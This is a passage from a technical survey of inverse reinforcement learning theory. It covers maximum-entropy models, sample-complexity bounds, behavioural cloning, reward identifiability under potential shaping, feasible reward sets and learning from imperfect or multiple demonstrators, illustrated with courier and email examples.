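Zhu and colleagues read each demonstration as a single Plackett–Luce choice. Let 𝒯(s) be the set of all trajectories that start from state s, and let φ(τ) be the sum of the features along trajectory τ. An expert who starts from s produces τ with probability

P(τ | s) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(θ·φ(τ′)), where the sum runs over every τ′ in 𝒯(s).

This is the maximum-entropy IRL model. The learner again estimates θ by maximum likelihood, this time from n demonstrations. The assumptions behind the comparison theorems change in three ways.

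- **The world fixes the choice set.** It contains whatever trajectories the transitions allow. The learner therefore has to know the transitions to write down the likelihood, whereas with comparisons it needed them only to choose a policy.
- **Transitions are deterministic.** The formula lets the expert choose a whole trajectory, including the parts that depend on luck. Suppose she can take nothing or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and each unit is worth 1 to her. The formula gives "gamble and win" a probability of 0.79 and "gamble and lose" 0.11, as if a fair gamble paid off 88% of the time.
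- **The choice set is huge.** Two actions at each of ten steps give 1,024 trajectories.

Fitting the model doesn't require a list of them. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

(average features of the demonstrations) − (average features under the model).

Ziebart and colleagues compute the second average from how often the model expects to visit each state. The calculation takes two passes. The backward pass starts at the last step and sets

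V_h(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s′)),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and V is zero after the last step. At the first step, V is the logarithm of the denominator in the likelihood. The model takes action a in state s with probability exp(r(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s′) − V_h(s)), and the forward pass uses these probabilities to work out the expected visits.

On a grid of 400 squares, with four possible moves at each of 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ trajectories but only 160,000 combinations of step, square and move. There are far fewer combinations because many trajectories pass through the same square. This advantage disappears when the system writes text, because the state is then the whole text so far, and texts that differ can't later become the same.

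### The first bound

Write |𝒯| for the largest number of trajectories available from any starting state. Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 6.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√(|𝒯|²·(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Apart from |𝒯|², this bound has the same form as the one for comparisons. The matrix Σ, which averaged x xᵀ over the pairs that people saw in the comparison setting, here averages it over all pairs of trajectories that were possible from the observed starting states, whichever one the expert took.

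In the email example, Σ has full rank even if the expert writes A a hundred times in a row, because B and C were available each time. Coverage fails only if some feature, or combination of features, is the same along every trajectory from each starting state.

For two actions over ten steps, |𝒯|² is about a million, so the bound requires about a million times as many demonstrations as it would without this factor. The proof in the paper's appendix introduces the factor when it bounds the noise, by replacing a matrix of rank at most d with a multiple of the identity. The factor does not weaken the bound in the curvature step, because the definition of Σ already divides by |𝒯|².

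Another problem with this noise step is that its stated bound, C·(d + log(1/δ)), doesn't grow with n. The bounded vector has a block of entries for every demonstration, so its squared length does grow with n. The printed constant γ = exp(−4LB)/2 also leaves out the horizon, because it bounds the reward of one step, while the formula contains the sum over H steps.

A more direct calculation avoids any dependence on |𝒯|. The gradient at the true weights is, up to sign, an average of n independent terms φ(τ_i) − φ̄, where φ̄ is the mean of φ under the true model. Each term has covariance F, which is also the curvature of the loss at the true weights. The expected squared length of the gradient in the F⁻¹ norm is therefore exactly d/n.

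To return to the Σ-norm, let R be the largest difference in total reward between two trajectories under any permitted weights. No trajectory's probability differs from 1/|𝒯| by more than a factor e^R, so F lies between e^(−R)·Σ/2 and e^R·Σ/2. Repeating the argument for comparisons then gives an expected squared error of at most

8·e^(3R)·d/n.

This bound can still be very large. If the total reward varies by at most 2, e^(3R) is about 400. If the reward at each of ten steps varies by 1, R is 10 and e^(3R) is about 10¹³. That is far more than the million it replaces. As with comparisons, the difficulty comes from the range of rewards.

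Zhu and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the dependence on |𝒯|, by splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons between the observed trajectory and each alternative. The Plackett–Luce model permits this split, as it does for rankings, but a learner that forms every pair still has to list all the trajectories.

They also analyse an expert who chooses one action at a time. She picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q⋆(s,a)), where Q⋆ is the total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. If Q⋆ is linear in known features, Lemma 6.3 gives the same bound with |𝒜|², the square of the number of actions, in place of |𝒯|². With two actions, the factor is 4 instead of a million.

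Zhu and colleagues combine the lemma for whole trajectories with pessimism to bound the loss of the learned policy, as they did for comparisons. They leave this step open for the lemma on single actions, as they did for comparisons of single actions.

### How much one demonstration tells the learner

The matrix Σ weights all pairs of trajectories equally, but the expert's choices provide more information about some pairs than others. The curvature F weights each pair in proportion to the product of the two trajectories' probabilities. F is the Fisher information of one observation, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly the inverse of the total information.

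Suppose an expert chooses among three actions with rewards 4, 0 and 0. She picks the best one 96.5% of the time and each of the others 1.8% of the time. The table compares the information in one demonstration with that in one direct comparison.

| What the learner wants to know | One demonstration | One direct comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between the two poor actions | 0.0088 | 0.25 | 1/28 |
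| The best action's reward, if it knows the other two | 0.0341 | 0.0177 | 1.9 |
| The best action's lead over one poor action, if it doesn't know the other's reward | 0.0174 | 0.0177 | 0.98 |

The first ratio arises because the expert picks one of the two poor actions only once in about 28 demonstrations, and her other choices don't reveal which of the two she prefers. Estimating this gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 direct comparisons or about 2,800 demonstrations.

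If only the best action's reward is unknown, a demonstration is worth almost two comparisons, because it compares the best action with two others instead of one. This advantage depends on knowing the rewards of both other actions. Otherwise, a choice of the third action gives no information about the reward gap between the first two, and a demonstration is worth slightly less than one comparison.

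In the email example, the rewards are closer together and demonstrations give more precise estimates than comparisons. After n demonstrations, the variance of the estimated weight is about 10.2/n for courtesy and 3.2/n for length. With n comparisons divided equally among the three pairs, the variances are 22.4/n and 3.7/n. It would take about 220 comparisons to learn the weight on courtesy as precisely as from 100 demonstrations. This calculation assumes that the expert considered all three emails.

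To imitate the expert, a learner hardly needs to know the gap between two actions that the expert almost never takes. It therefore makes sense to measure errors with F instead of Σ, so that an error counts only to the extent that it changes behaviour.

### When transitions are random

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses this measure and also allows chance to affect the outcomes of the expert's actions. The expert maximises her total reward plus a bonus at every step for the entropy, or randomness, of her choice. Giving the bonus a weight of 1 matches the formulas above, and any other weight only rescales the reward.

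The backward pass replaces V_{h+1}(s′) with its average over the possible next states and is otherwise unchanged. The expert now accepts the gamble with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and wins half the gambles she accepts.

There are two natural ways to fit a reward to such an expert. One is maximum likelihood, applied to her actions in the states she reached. The other is min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which her behaviour falls least short of the best possible. For linear rewards, it minimises

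J⋆(θ) − θ·φ̂,

where φ̂ is the average of φ(τ) over the demonstrations and J⋆(θ) is the highest achievable value of reward plus entropy under weights θ. The "max" in the name refers to the maximum over policies inside J⋆. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that two well-known methods, maximum causal entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning, rest on this formulation.

For any single demonstration, the two losses satisfy

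(negative log-likelihood) = (min-max loss) + Σ_h [V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − its average given s_h and a_h].

The sum measures luck, including luck in the starting state. It is positive if the expert reached better states than she could have expected. Luck averages to zero, so with unlimited data the two methods are equivalent. In a finite sample, good and bad luck don't cancel exactly, so the methods agree only if nothing is random.

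The difference affects how hard the losses are to minimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with two states, x and y. The expert starts in x, where action a takes her to y and action b takes her to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and action b earns nothing. In the single demonstration, she takes b, lands in y and then takes a.

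| Weights (θ_x, θ_y) | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), halfway between | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it isn't convex, and an algorithm that always moves downhill might stop at a poor solution. The min-max loss is always convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in the weights. Nobody knows whether maximum likelihood is computationally feasible in general when transitions are random.

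### A bound without the number of trajectories

Let θ⋆ be the weights that min-max IRL would find with unlimited data, and let F be the curvature of its loss there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖²_F ≤ C·[d_eff·log(1/δ)/n + B_φ²·log²(1/δ)/(λ_min·n²)].

Here B_φ bounds the length of φ(τ), λ_min is the smallest curvature in any direction, and d_eff is the effective dimension, defined as the trace of Cov(φ(τ))·F⁻¹. If transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model, the covariance equals F, so d_eff equals d. The number of trajectories does not appear.

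In the proof, the data affect the loss only through φ̂, which multiplies θ, so sampling error changes the loss's linear term but not its curvature. Moving the weights a distance of 1/B_A changes the curvature by at most a factor of e in any direction, where B_A is 2B_φ for deterministic transitions and at most 2H·B_φ for random ones. Near the minimum, the error in θ̂ is therefore at most 1.6 times the error in φ̂, measured with F⁻¹. The last step is to bound the error in φ̂, which is an average of n independent vectors.

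The same theorem bounds the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the learner's. If no candidate reward explains the expert, this divergence is at most a constant times that of the best candidate, plus a term of order d_eff/n. No assumption requires the expert to visit every state. The others are:

- The reward is linear in known features.
- The demonstrations are independent.
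- The learner knows the transitions well enough to calculate J⋆.
- The curvature is positive in every direction. This fails if some change of weights, such as potential shaping, leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, and the result then covers only the remaining directions.

Random transitions make d_eff larger. If the only feature in the gamble is the amount won, maximum likelihood estimates its weight from how often the expert gambles and has an effective dimension of 1. Min-max IRL uses her average winnings, which also vary with luck, and has an effective dimension of 4.7. It therefore needs nearly five times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. It is an open question whether an algorithm can need as few demonstrations as maximum likelihood and be as easy to optimise as min-max IRL.

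For deterministic transitions, no method can improve on the rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, even if the learner already knows that the weights lie in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, every estimator has a squared error of at least c·d/n with probability at least 1/2 for some weights in that neighbourhood, once n is large enough. The proof places at least 8^d candidate weight vectors so close together that no estimator can reliably use n demonstrations to tell them apart. The constant c is about 0.00014, so the result establishes how the error scales but gives little indication of how many demonstrations a given task needs.

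The upper bound is loose in the other direction. In the email example, the standard errors after 100 demonstrations would be about 0.32 for courtesy and 0.18 for length, but with the constants in the proof, the theorem doesn't apply until n reaches about 71,000 (for δ = 0.05). A second version holds for every n but multiplies the bound on the squared error by up to (1 + 2·B_A·B)², where B bounds the length of the weights.

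### Is the new rate faster?

The word "fast" in the paper's title refers to the rate 1/n, rather than the 1/√n of several earlier results on IRL. Those results bounded how far the learner's loss lies above its minimum. Zhu and colleagues bounded the error in the weights by a multiple of 1/√n, so their bound on the squared error depends on n in the same way as this paper's, as 1/n.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
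|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Deterministic | Deterministic or random |
| Leading term of the squared error | \|𝒯\|²·d/(γ²n) | d_eff/n |
| Weight given to a pair of trajectories (deterministic case) | Equal | Product of their probabilities |
| Expert who fits no candidate reward | Not covered | Covered, relative to the best candidate |

In the email example, with L = √10 and B = √5, the factor |𝒯|²/γ² in the older bound is about 10²⁶. The factor (1 + 2·B_A·B)² in the newer bound is about 860, and converting from F to Σ multiplies it by at most 15. An exponential dependence on rewards remains, because F can be exponentially small in directions that involve only poor options, as with the rewards 4, 0 and 0. This dependence affects the newer bound only when estimating the reward in those directions.

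A KL divergence of order 1/n also guarantees only that the gap between the learner's average reward and the expert's shrinks as 1/√n. In the email example, the expected divergence after 1,000 demonstrations is about 0.001. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence, so the learner's average reward can differ from the expert's by up to 0.045. Ten times as many demonstrations would reduce this bound to 0.014. However, if the expert fits the model and the entropy bonus counts as part of the objective, the loss falls as 1/n, for the same reason as under a KL penalty.

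### Copying the expert without a reward

Behavioural cloning learns a policy from demonstrations without estimating a reward. The learner picks a class of policies and finds the one that makes the expert's actions most probable. The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities.

For a single step, cloning and IRL can be the same procedure. A policy proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)) is both a log-linear policy and the maximum-entropy model of an expert with reward θ·φ, so the two methods give the same θ̂ from the same data. They differ when actions affect later states, because IRL then uses the transitions to compute how later rewards should affect the expert's current choices, while cloning has to learn those choices from the demonstrations.

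Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their result with a 2024 theorem on behavior cloning by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra. If the policy class contains the expert's policy and isn't too complex, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the cloned policy's trajectory distributions falls as 1/n with n demonstrations. This distance ranges from 0 to 2 and never exceeds the KL divergence. For log-linear policies with d features, the rate is d/n, the same as for IRL with d reward features and deterministic transitions.

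Cloning is also a special case of IRL in which the reward already encodes the whole policy. Given any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, each policy π defines a reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s). An expert with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, because every state has the same future value, zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max IRL over these rewards is equivalent to cloning over the original policies, for any sample and even with random transitions.

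They also apply the cloning analysis to maximum-likelihood IRL. For an expert who fits the model, the squared Hellinger distance is at most of order

(d/n)·log(e + B·B_A·n/d) + log(1/δ)/n.

This bound requires no minimum number of demonstrations and depends only logarithmically on the limit on the weights. It applies to the learner's behaviour, not to the accuracy of the weights. If the expert doesn't fit the model, the bound also depends on the largest ratio of the expert's probability for a trajectory to the best candidate's, and this ratio can be infinite.

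A cloned policy can serve as a step towards a reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first fit the policy and then look for a reward that explains it. They consider tasks that never end, in which each step counts for a fraction g of the one before. With an entropy weight of 1, the rewards that explain a policy π are exactly those of the form

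r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + f(s) − g·(average of f over the next states),

for any suitable function f. They choose the f that makes the average squared reward smallest over the situations and actions the expert encounters. This is a convention, so the result is one representative of the rewards that fit, which need not be the one the expert had in mind.

The choice of f is a projection, which can't increase distances, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in log π. Belomestny and colleagues bound its average square by the error of the cloned policy times log(1/α) + 2, up to constants, where α is the smallest probability that the policy class allows for any action. At α = 0.01, this factor is 6.6.

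The method doesn't need a linear reward, but this flexibility can require a lot of data. If states have m coordinates and the expert's value function has k derivatives, the squared error after N observed steps is of order N^(−2k/(2k+m)), ignoring logarithms. With k = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data when m = 4 and 64 times as much when m = 20. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that no estimator can achieve a faster worst-case rate without further assumptions.

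Belomestny and colleagues assume one long sequence of observations instead of many independent trajectories. Successive states resemble each other, so the effective number of observations is N divided by the time it takes for states to become nearly independent of earlier ones. They also give a version that estimates the effect of unknown transitions from the same sequence, but this adds error terms.

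### Which approach needs fewer demonstrations?

Whether IRL or cloning needs fewer demonstrations depends on whether the reward or the policy has the simpler description. Suppose a courier moves around a map of 400 squares, with four possible moves in each, and cares about distance, tolls and traffic lights. IRL has to estimate three weights. Cloning without further structure has to estimate three free probabilities per square, or 1,200 in total, and more if the courier's choices also depend on the time left. The bounds of order d/n then suggest that cloning needs at least 400 times as many demonstrations. IRL has this advantage because it uses the map, which the learner must know.

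The comparison reverses for a courier who turns right at most junctions out of habit. A single number describes her policy, but probably no reward that combines distance, tolls and traffic lights makes it soft-optimal. Cloning can learn the habit from a few demonstrations, while IRL converges to the best explanation its features allow, which may describe her badly no matter how much data it has.

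Even then, IRL can do well by a narrower standard, in which the developer judges the learned policy by some reward θ′·φ in the learner's class. If the min-max loss reaches its minimum inside the permitted range of weights, the learned policy's average features equal φ̂ exactly. Its shortfall relative to the expert is then θ′·(φ̄_E − φ̂), where φ̄_E is the expert's true average. This shortfall is only the sampling error in one average, whether or not the model explains the expert's choices. In the email example, its standard deviation after 100 demonstrations is 0.065.

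Matching the expert may also be too modest a goal. In the email example, the expert sends a worse email than A one time in three, so her average reward is 0.58, while always sending A would give a reward of 1. A perfect clone reproduces these lapses. A learner that has inferred the reward can maximise it instead, but this assumes the expert's lapses are noise, which her demonstrations alone can't confirm.

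## What demonstrations cannot reveal, and choosing where the expert acts

More demonstrations improve the estimated reward only in the directions that affect what the expert does. When a task has several steps, many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, and no amount of data from one environment can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if the learned policy is used only in that environment, but it can do a lot of harm elsewhere unless the learner has also seen the expert act under different conditions.

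### Two rewards for the same courier

A courier starts at a depot, and her task ends when she reaches the customer. She can drive there directly or go by way of a bridge, from which a delivery is worth more. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so the discount factor γ is 0.5. (In earlier sections, γ was the smallest slope of the sigmoid.)

| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
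|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Drive directly | Customer | 1 | −1 |
| Depot | Go to the bridge | Bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | Deliver | Customer | 4 | 0 |
| Bridge | Turn back | Depot | 0 | −3 |

Under the true reward, the route over the bridge earns 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the direct route earns 1, so the courier should take the bridge. The shaped rewards come from the formula

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

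where the potential Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task, and E averages over the possible next states s′. Here Φ is 2 at the depot and 4 at the bridge, so turning back earns 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3.

Along any route, each step adds the potential that the next step subtracts, so everything cancels except −Φ at the start. Every route from the depot therefore loses 2, and the best route stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999. The two rewards still describe different motives, because the courier values deliveries under the true reward but only avoids mistakes under the shaped one, where nothing she does earns a positive reward.

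### What each kind of data determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain consistent with unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives their results for rewards that depend only on state and action, and for people whose consistency β is known.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
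|---|---|
| Optimal expert | The potential, and how bad each mistake is |
| Soft-optimal expert | The potential |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | A potential that is equal at all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |

These results leave aside states that nobody can reach, about which no data are available.

A perfectly optimal courier always takes the bridge. Her choices show that driving directly is worse, but not by how much, so the shaped reward would explain them just as well with −100 in place of −1. Skalse and colleagues rule out a reward of zero everywhere by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time.

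A soft-optimal courier also makes mistakes, and how often she makes each one shows how much worse it is than the best action. With an entropy weight of 1, she takes the bridge 74% of the time and, once there, delivers 94% of the time. These frequencies still do not determine the function of the state that Belomestny and colleagues fixed by convention. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this function is the expert's value function, so one number per state remains free. The example has four unknown rewards, but the courier's behaviour gives only two probabilities, one at the depot and one at the bridge, so the values of those two states remain free.

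Comparisons of whole trajectories also cannot distinguish the true reward from the shaped one if every trajectory starts at the depot, because shaping lowers all their rewards by the same amount. If some start at the bridge, people's answers reveal whether the potential differs between the two places. Comparisons of trajectory fragments can distinguish the two rewards. For example, a person comparing delivery from the bridge with stopping there and doing nothing would prefer the delivery 98% of the time under the true reward, but only half the time under the shaped one.

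Comparisons also provide more information than demonstrations when outcomes are random and the reward can depend on them. An expert behaves the same way whether a gamble gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability or always gives 1. But a person who compares a winning trajectory with a losing one will prefer the win 88% of the time if the rewards are 2 and 0, and 50% of the time if both are 1.

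This last result depends on noise in people's answers. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. A learner could infer that 2 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0, but not whether a 50-50 gamble between 2 and 0 is better than a certain 1.

### When the environment changes

The remaining ambiguity is usually harmless when a policy is trained and used in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues found that almost every data source they studied determines the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in that environment. Noise-free comparisons are the exception, because of the problem with gambles.

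Now suppose the bridge closes and anyone who heads for it ends up back at the depot. Under the true reward, the courier should drive directly and earn 1. The learned, shaped reward perfectly explained the expert's behavior on the old map, but it now gives −1 for driving directly and 0 for heading for the closed bridge. A policy trained on it therefore keeps heading for the bridge and never delivers anything.

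Rewards that depend on outcomes can fail after a much smaller change. Suppose the gamble pays x for a loss and 2 − x for a win. At even odds its average is 1 for every x, so the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal x. If the chance of winning rises to 60%, the average becomes 1.2 − 0.2x, which can be any number, depending on x. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, however slightly, the learned reward can take any average value in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state and have no known bound. Under more favourable conditions, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) proves guarantees for transfer to environments that are similar enough to the original.

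Watching experts with the same reward in two different environments can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the expert's actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second change the reward in the same way. Paul Rolland and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

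The courier example shows that a second environment may not be enough. A learner that watches her on the old map and with the bridge closed still can't detect a potential that is equal at the depot and the bridge, because such a potential changes each action's reward by the same amount on both maps. The learner could detect it by also watching her on a third map, where deliveries from the bridge sometimes fail and leave her there, or by watching a second courier on the old map with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The second courier gives more weight to what happens after the bridge, which lets the learner separate the immediate reward of going there from the value of being there.

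Two environments that are enough in principle may be too similar to be useful in practice. The learner recovers the value of being at the bridge by dividing by the difference between the two couriers' discount factors. Errors in the estimated choice probabilities therefore distort that value about four times as much when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.6 as when they are 0.5 and 0.9, and compensating takes roughly 16 times as many demonstrations.

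A deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second environment, because an expert with two steps left faces a different problem from one with ten. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the value of the final state is known. For deterministic transitions, it is enough that the expert can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, and that the horizon is at least d + 1.

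These results assume unlimited data. For finite samples, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an algorithm that looks for one reward under which the experts in all the environments are nearly optimal. The paper proves that any efficient method for finding a good policy from a reward yields an efficient method for finding such a reward. However, the algorithm does not choose the environments.

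### Estimating every reward that fits

If the data come from one environment, a learner can report the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that explain the expert's behavior, instead of picking one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits a 2021 paper by Alberto Maria Metelli and others with the first analysis of how much data it takes to estimate this set.

For an optimal expert and a horizon of H steps, the set has an explicit form. A reward belongs to it if and only if

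r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s,a),

where V is any function of the step and state that is zero after the last step, and A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. The choice of V is potential shaping without a discount factor, and A contains the unknown costs of mistakes.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error by a Hausdorff distance. An estimated set is within ε of the true one if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε for every state, action and step. The learner may visit any state at will, try any action and ask what the expert would do. With N_s states and N_a actions, the number of observations it needs in the worst case is at least of order

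H³·N_s·N_a·(log(1/δ) + N_s)/ε²,

and a method that samples all states and actions equally often achieves this up to logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 52 million, constants aside. Much of this cost comes from the transition probabilities. From the expert, the learner only has to find out which actions she ever takes.

Extra assumptions about the reward can make the estimate less stable. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert chooses between two actions that each lead to one of two states. Her chosen action leads to the first state with probability just above one half, while the alternative leads to either state with equal probability. Her choice implies that the first state is at least as good as the second. If the learner estimates the probability for her action as just below one half, it draws the opposite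 conclusion, and the true and estimated feasible sets are at least 1 apart no matter how small the error.

In practice, a learner can rarely go straight to any state it chooses. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), David Lindner and colleagues let it explore an unknown environment by acting in it. Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a set of policies that might still be optimal and explores the regions that matter for them. The learner chooses where to explore, but the environment stays the same, so any ambiguity that comes from it remains.

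Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, put demonstrations and comparisons into one system of linear constraints. Let d_E(s,a) be the share of discounted time that the expert spends taking action a in state s. Her return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then the sum of r(s,a)·d_E(s,a). She is optimal if and only if some function v satisfies two conditions:

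- v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)] for every state and action, so no policy can earn more than v;
- the average of v over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the expert's scaled return, so she earns that maximum.

Both conditions are linear in r and v. With finite data, Kim and colleagues (2024) loosen them slightly. Under any reward that satisfies the loosened conditions, a policy that visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert does can outperform her by at most order B·√(N_s·N_a/n) plus further terms. One of those terms is (1 + B)·γ^H, where H is the number of steps after which demonstrations are cut off. In their experiments γ is 0.95 and H is 20, so this term alone is at least 0.72 on a scale where returns lie between −1 and 1, and the theorem guarantees little.

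Each comparison adds the constraint that the rejected trajectory's reward may exceed the chosen one's by at most a fixed slack. The method's main advantage is that it does not need the Bradley–Terry model, but its guarantee is weaker. If a reward fixed in advance satisfies all n constraints, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new comparison violates the slack is at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), about 4% for 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. This bound does not cover a learned reward, which is chosen after seeing the comparisons. With a million unrelated pairs of trajectories, a learner could fit the thousand it has seen and be wrong about all the rest.

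In simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear program recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than maximum likelihood, whether the data were demonstrations or comparisons. Adding comparisons to demonstrations improved its accuracy further. The simulated raters always chose the better trajectory, which favours the linear program because its constraints never need loosening when the answers are consistent.

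### Choosing one reward from the set

A developer has to choose a single reward to train a policy. Kim and colleagues (2024) pick the one that maximises the gap between the expert's return and that of a poor policy, such as a random one. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Others use prior knowledge to choose. For example, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward that changes least often over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each constant stretch as far as the data allow.

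Without such knowledge, one could choose a reward from the set arbitrarily or guard against the worst one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes minimising the average loss over the set as a compromise. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this amounts to maximising return under a single reward, the average or centroid of the set.

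The set is infinitely large, so the average depends on which part of it one includes. Limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1 looks neutral, but some expert policies then have a larger set of explanations than others and so count as more likely from the start. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the value function and the costs of mistakes, and prove that every policy they consider then has a set of the same size. The centroid also becomes very simple, apart from a change of scale:

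- For an optimal expert, it is 1 for her action and 0 for the others in every state she visits.
- For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often she takes the action.

If an optimal expert visits 100 states, each in at least 5% of her trajectories, then about 150 trajectories are enough to recover the first centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The learner needs more data from a soft-optimal expert, because it has to estimate probabilities instead of just noting which actions occur.

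Both centroids reward the learner for repeating the expert's actions. In one simulation, an expert moves right across a grid, and in the new environment every action is reversed. The learned policy still prefers the expert's actions, which now lead left. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the expert cared about the actions or the destination. The demonstrations don't reveal this, and averaging, though a reasonable way to handle ignorance, can't supply the missing information. For the courier, the reward log π is −0.31 for going to the bridge and −1.33 for driving directly. When the bridge is closed, heading for it forever earns −0.61, which is still more than driving directly earns, so this reward fails in the same way as the shaped one.

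### Experts who are not optimal

The feasible set derived by assuming an optimal expert contains the true reward only if the expert is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators instead. The developer declares an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. Each bound loosens the second condition of the linear program by a known amount, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints.

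If the declared bounds are correct, the set always contains the true reward, and new demonstrators never enlarge it. The set ends up close to the one an optimal expert would have produced under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared bounds are small. The second is that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint is almost tight at a correct reward and is violated on the way from there to the wrong one. This second condition can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

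This second condition can be hard to meet. Suppose a task has two equally frequent questions with two possible answers each, and one demonstrator gets only the first right while another gets only the second right. The developer correctly declares that both earn half the maximum. A reward that favours the wrong answers to both questions fits equally well, because under it each demonstrator also gets one question "right". More demonstrators of the same kind wouldn't help.

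In the experiments, the demonstrators had more in common. One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and otherwise headed for the same goal by ordinary moves. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent mistakes as preferences. A second experiment trained a reward for arithmetic tool use on top of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with up to five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned model scored the correct response higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

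The method replaces a model of how people err with a bound on how much they lose by erring. Developers may not know that bound either, so the paper suggests starting with a generous one and tightening it gradually.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) combines active learning with IRL. The learner has a fixed list of environments that differ only in their dynamics, meaning where the expert starts and what her actions lead to. In each round the learner picks one environment, and the expert, whose reward stays the same throughout, gives m demonstrations there. This suits settings where the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is scarce, such as a driving simulator or a robotics laboratory. The aim is to learn a reward that works in every environment on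 the list. The measure of success is the largest loss, including the entropy bonus, among policies trained on the learned reward in each environment.

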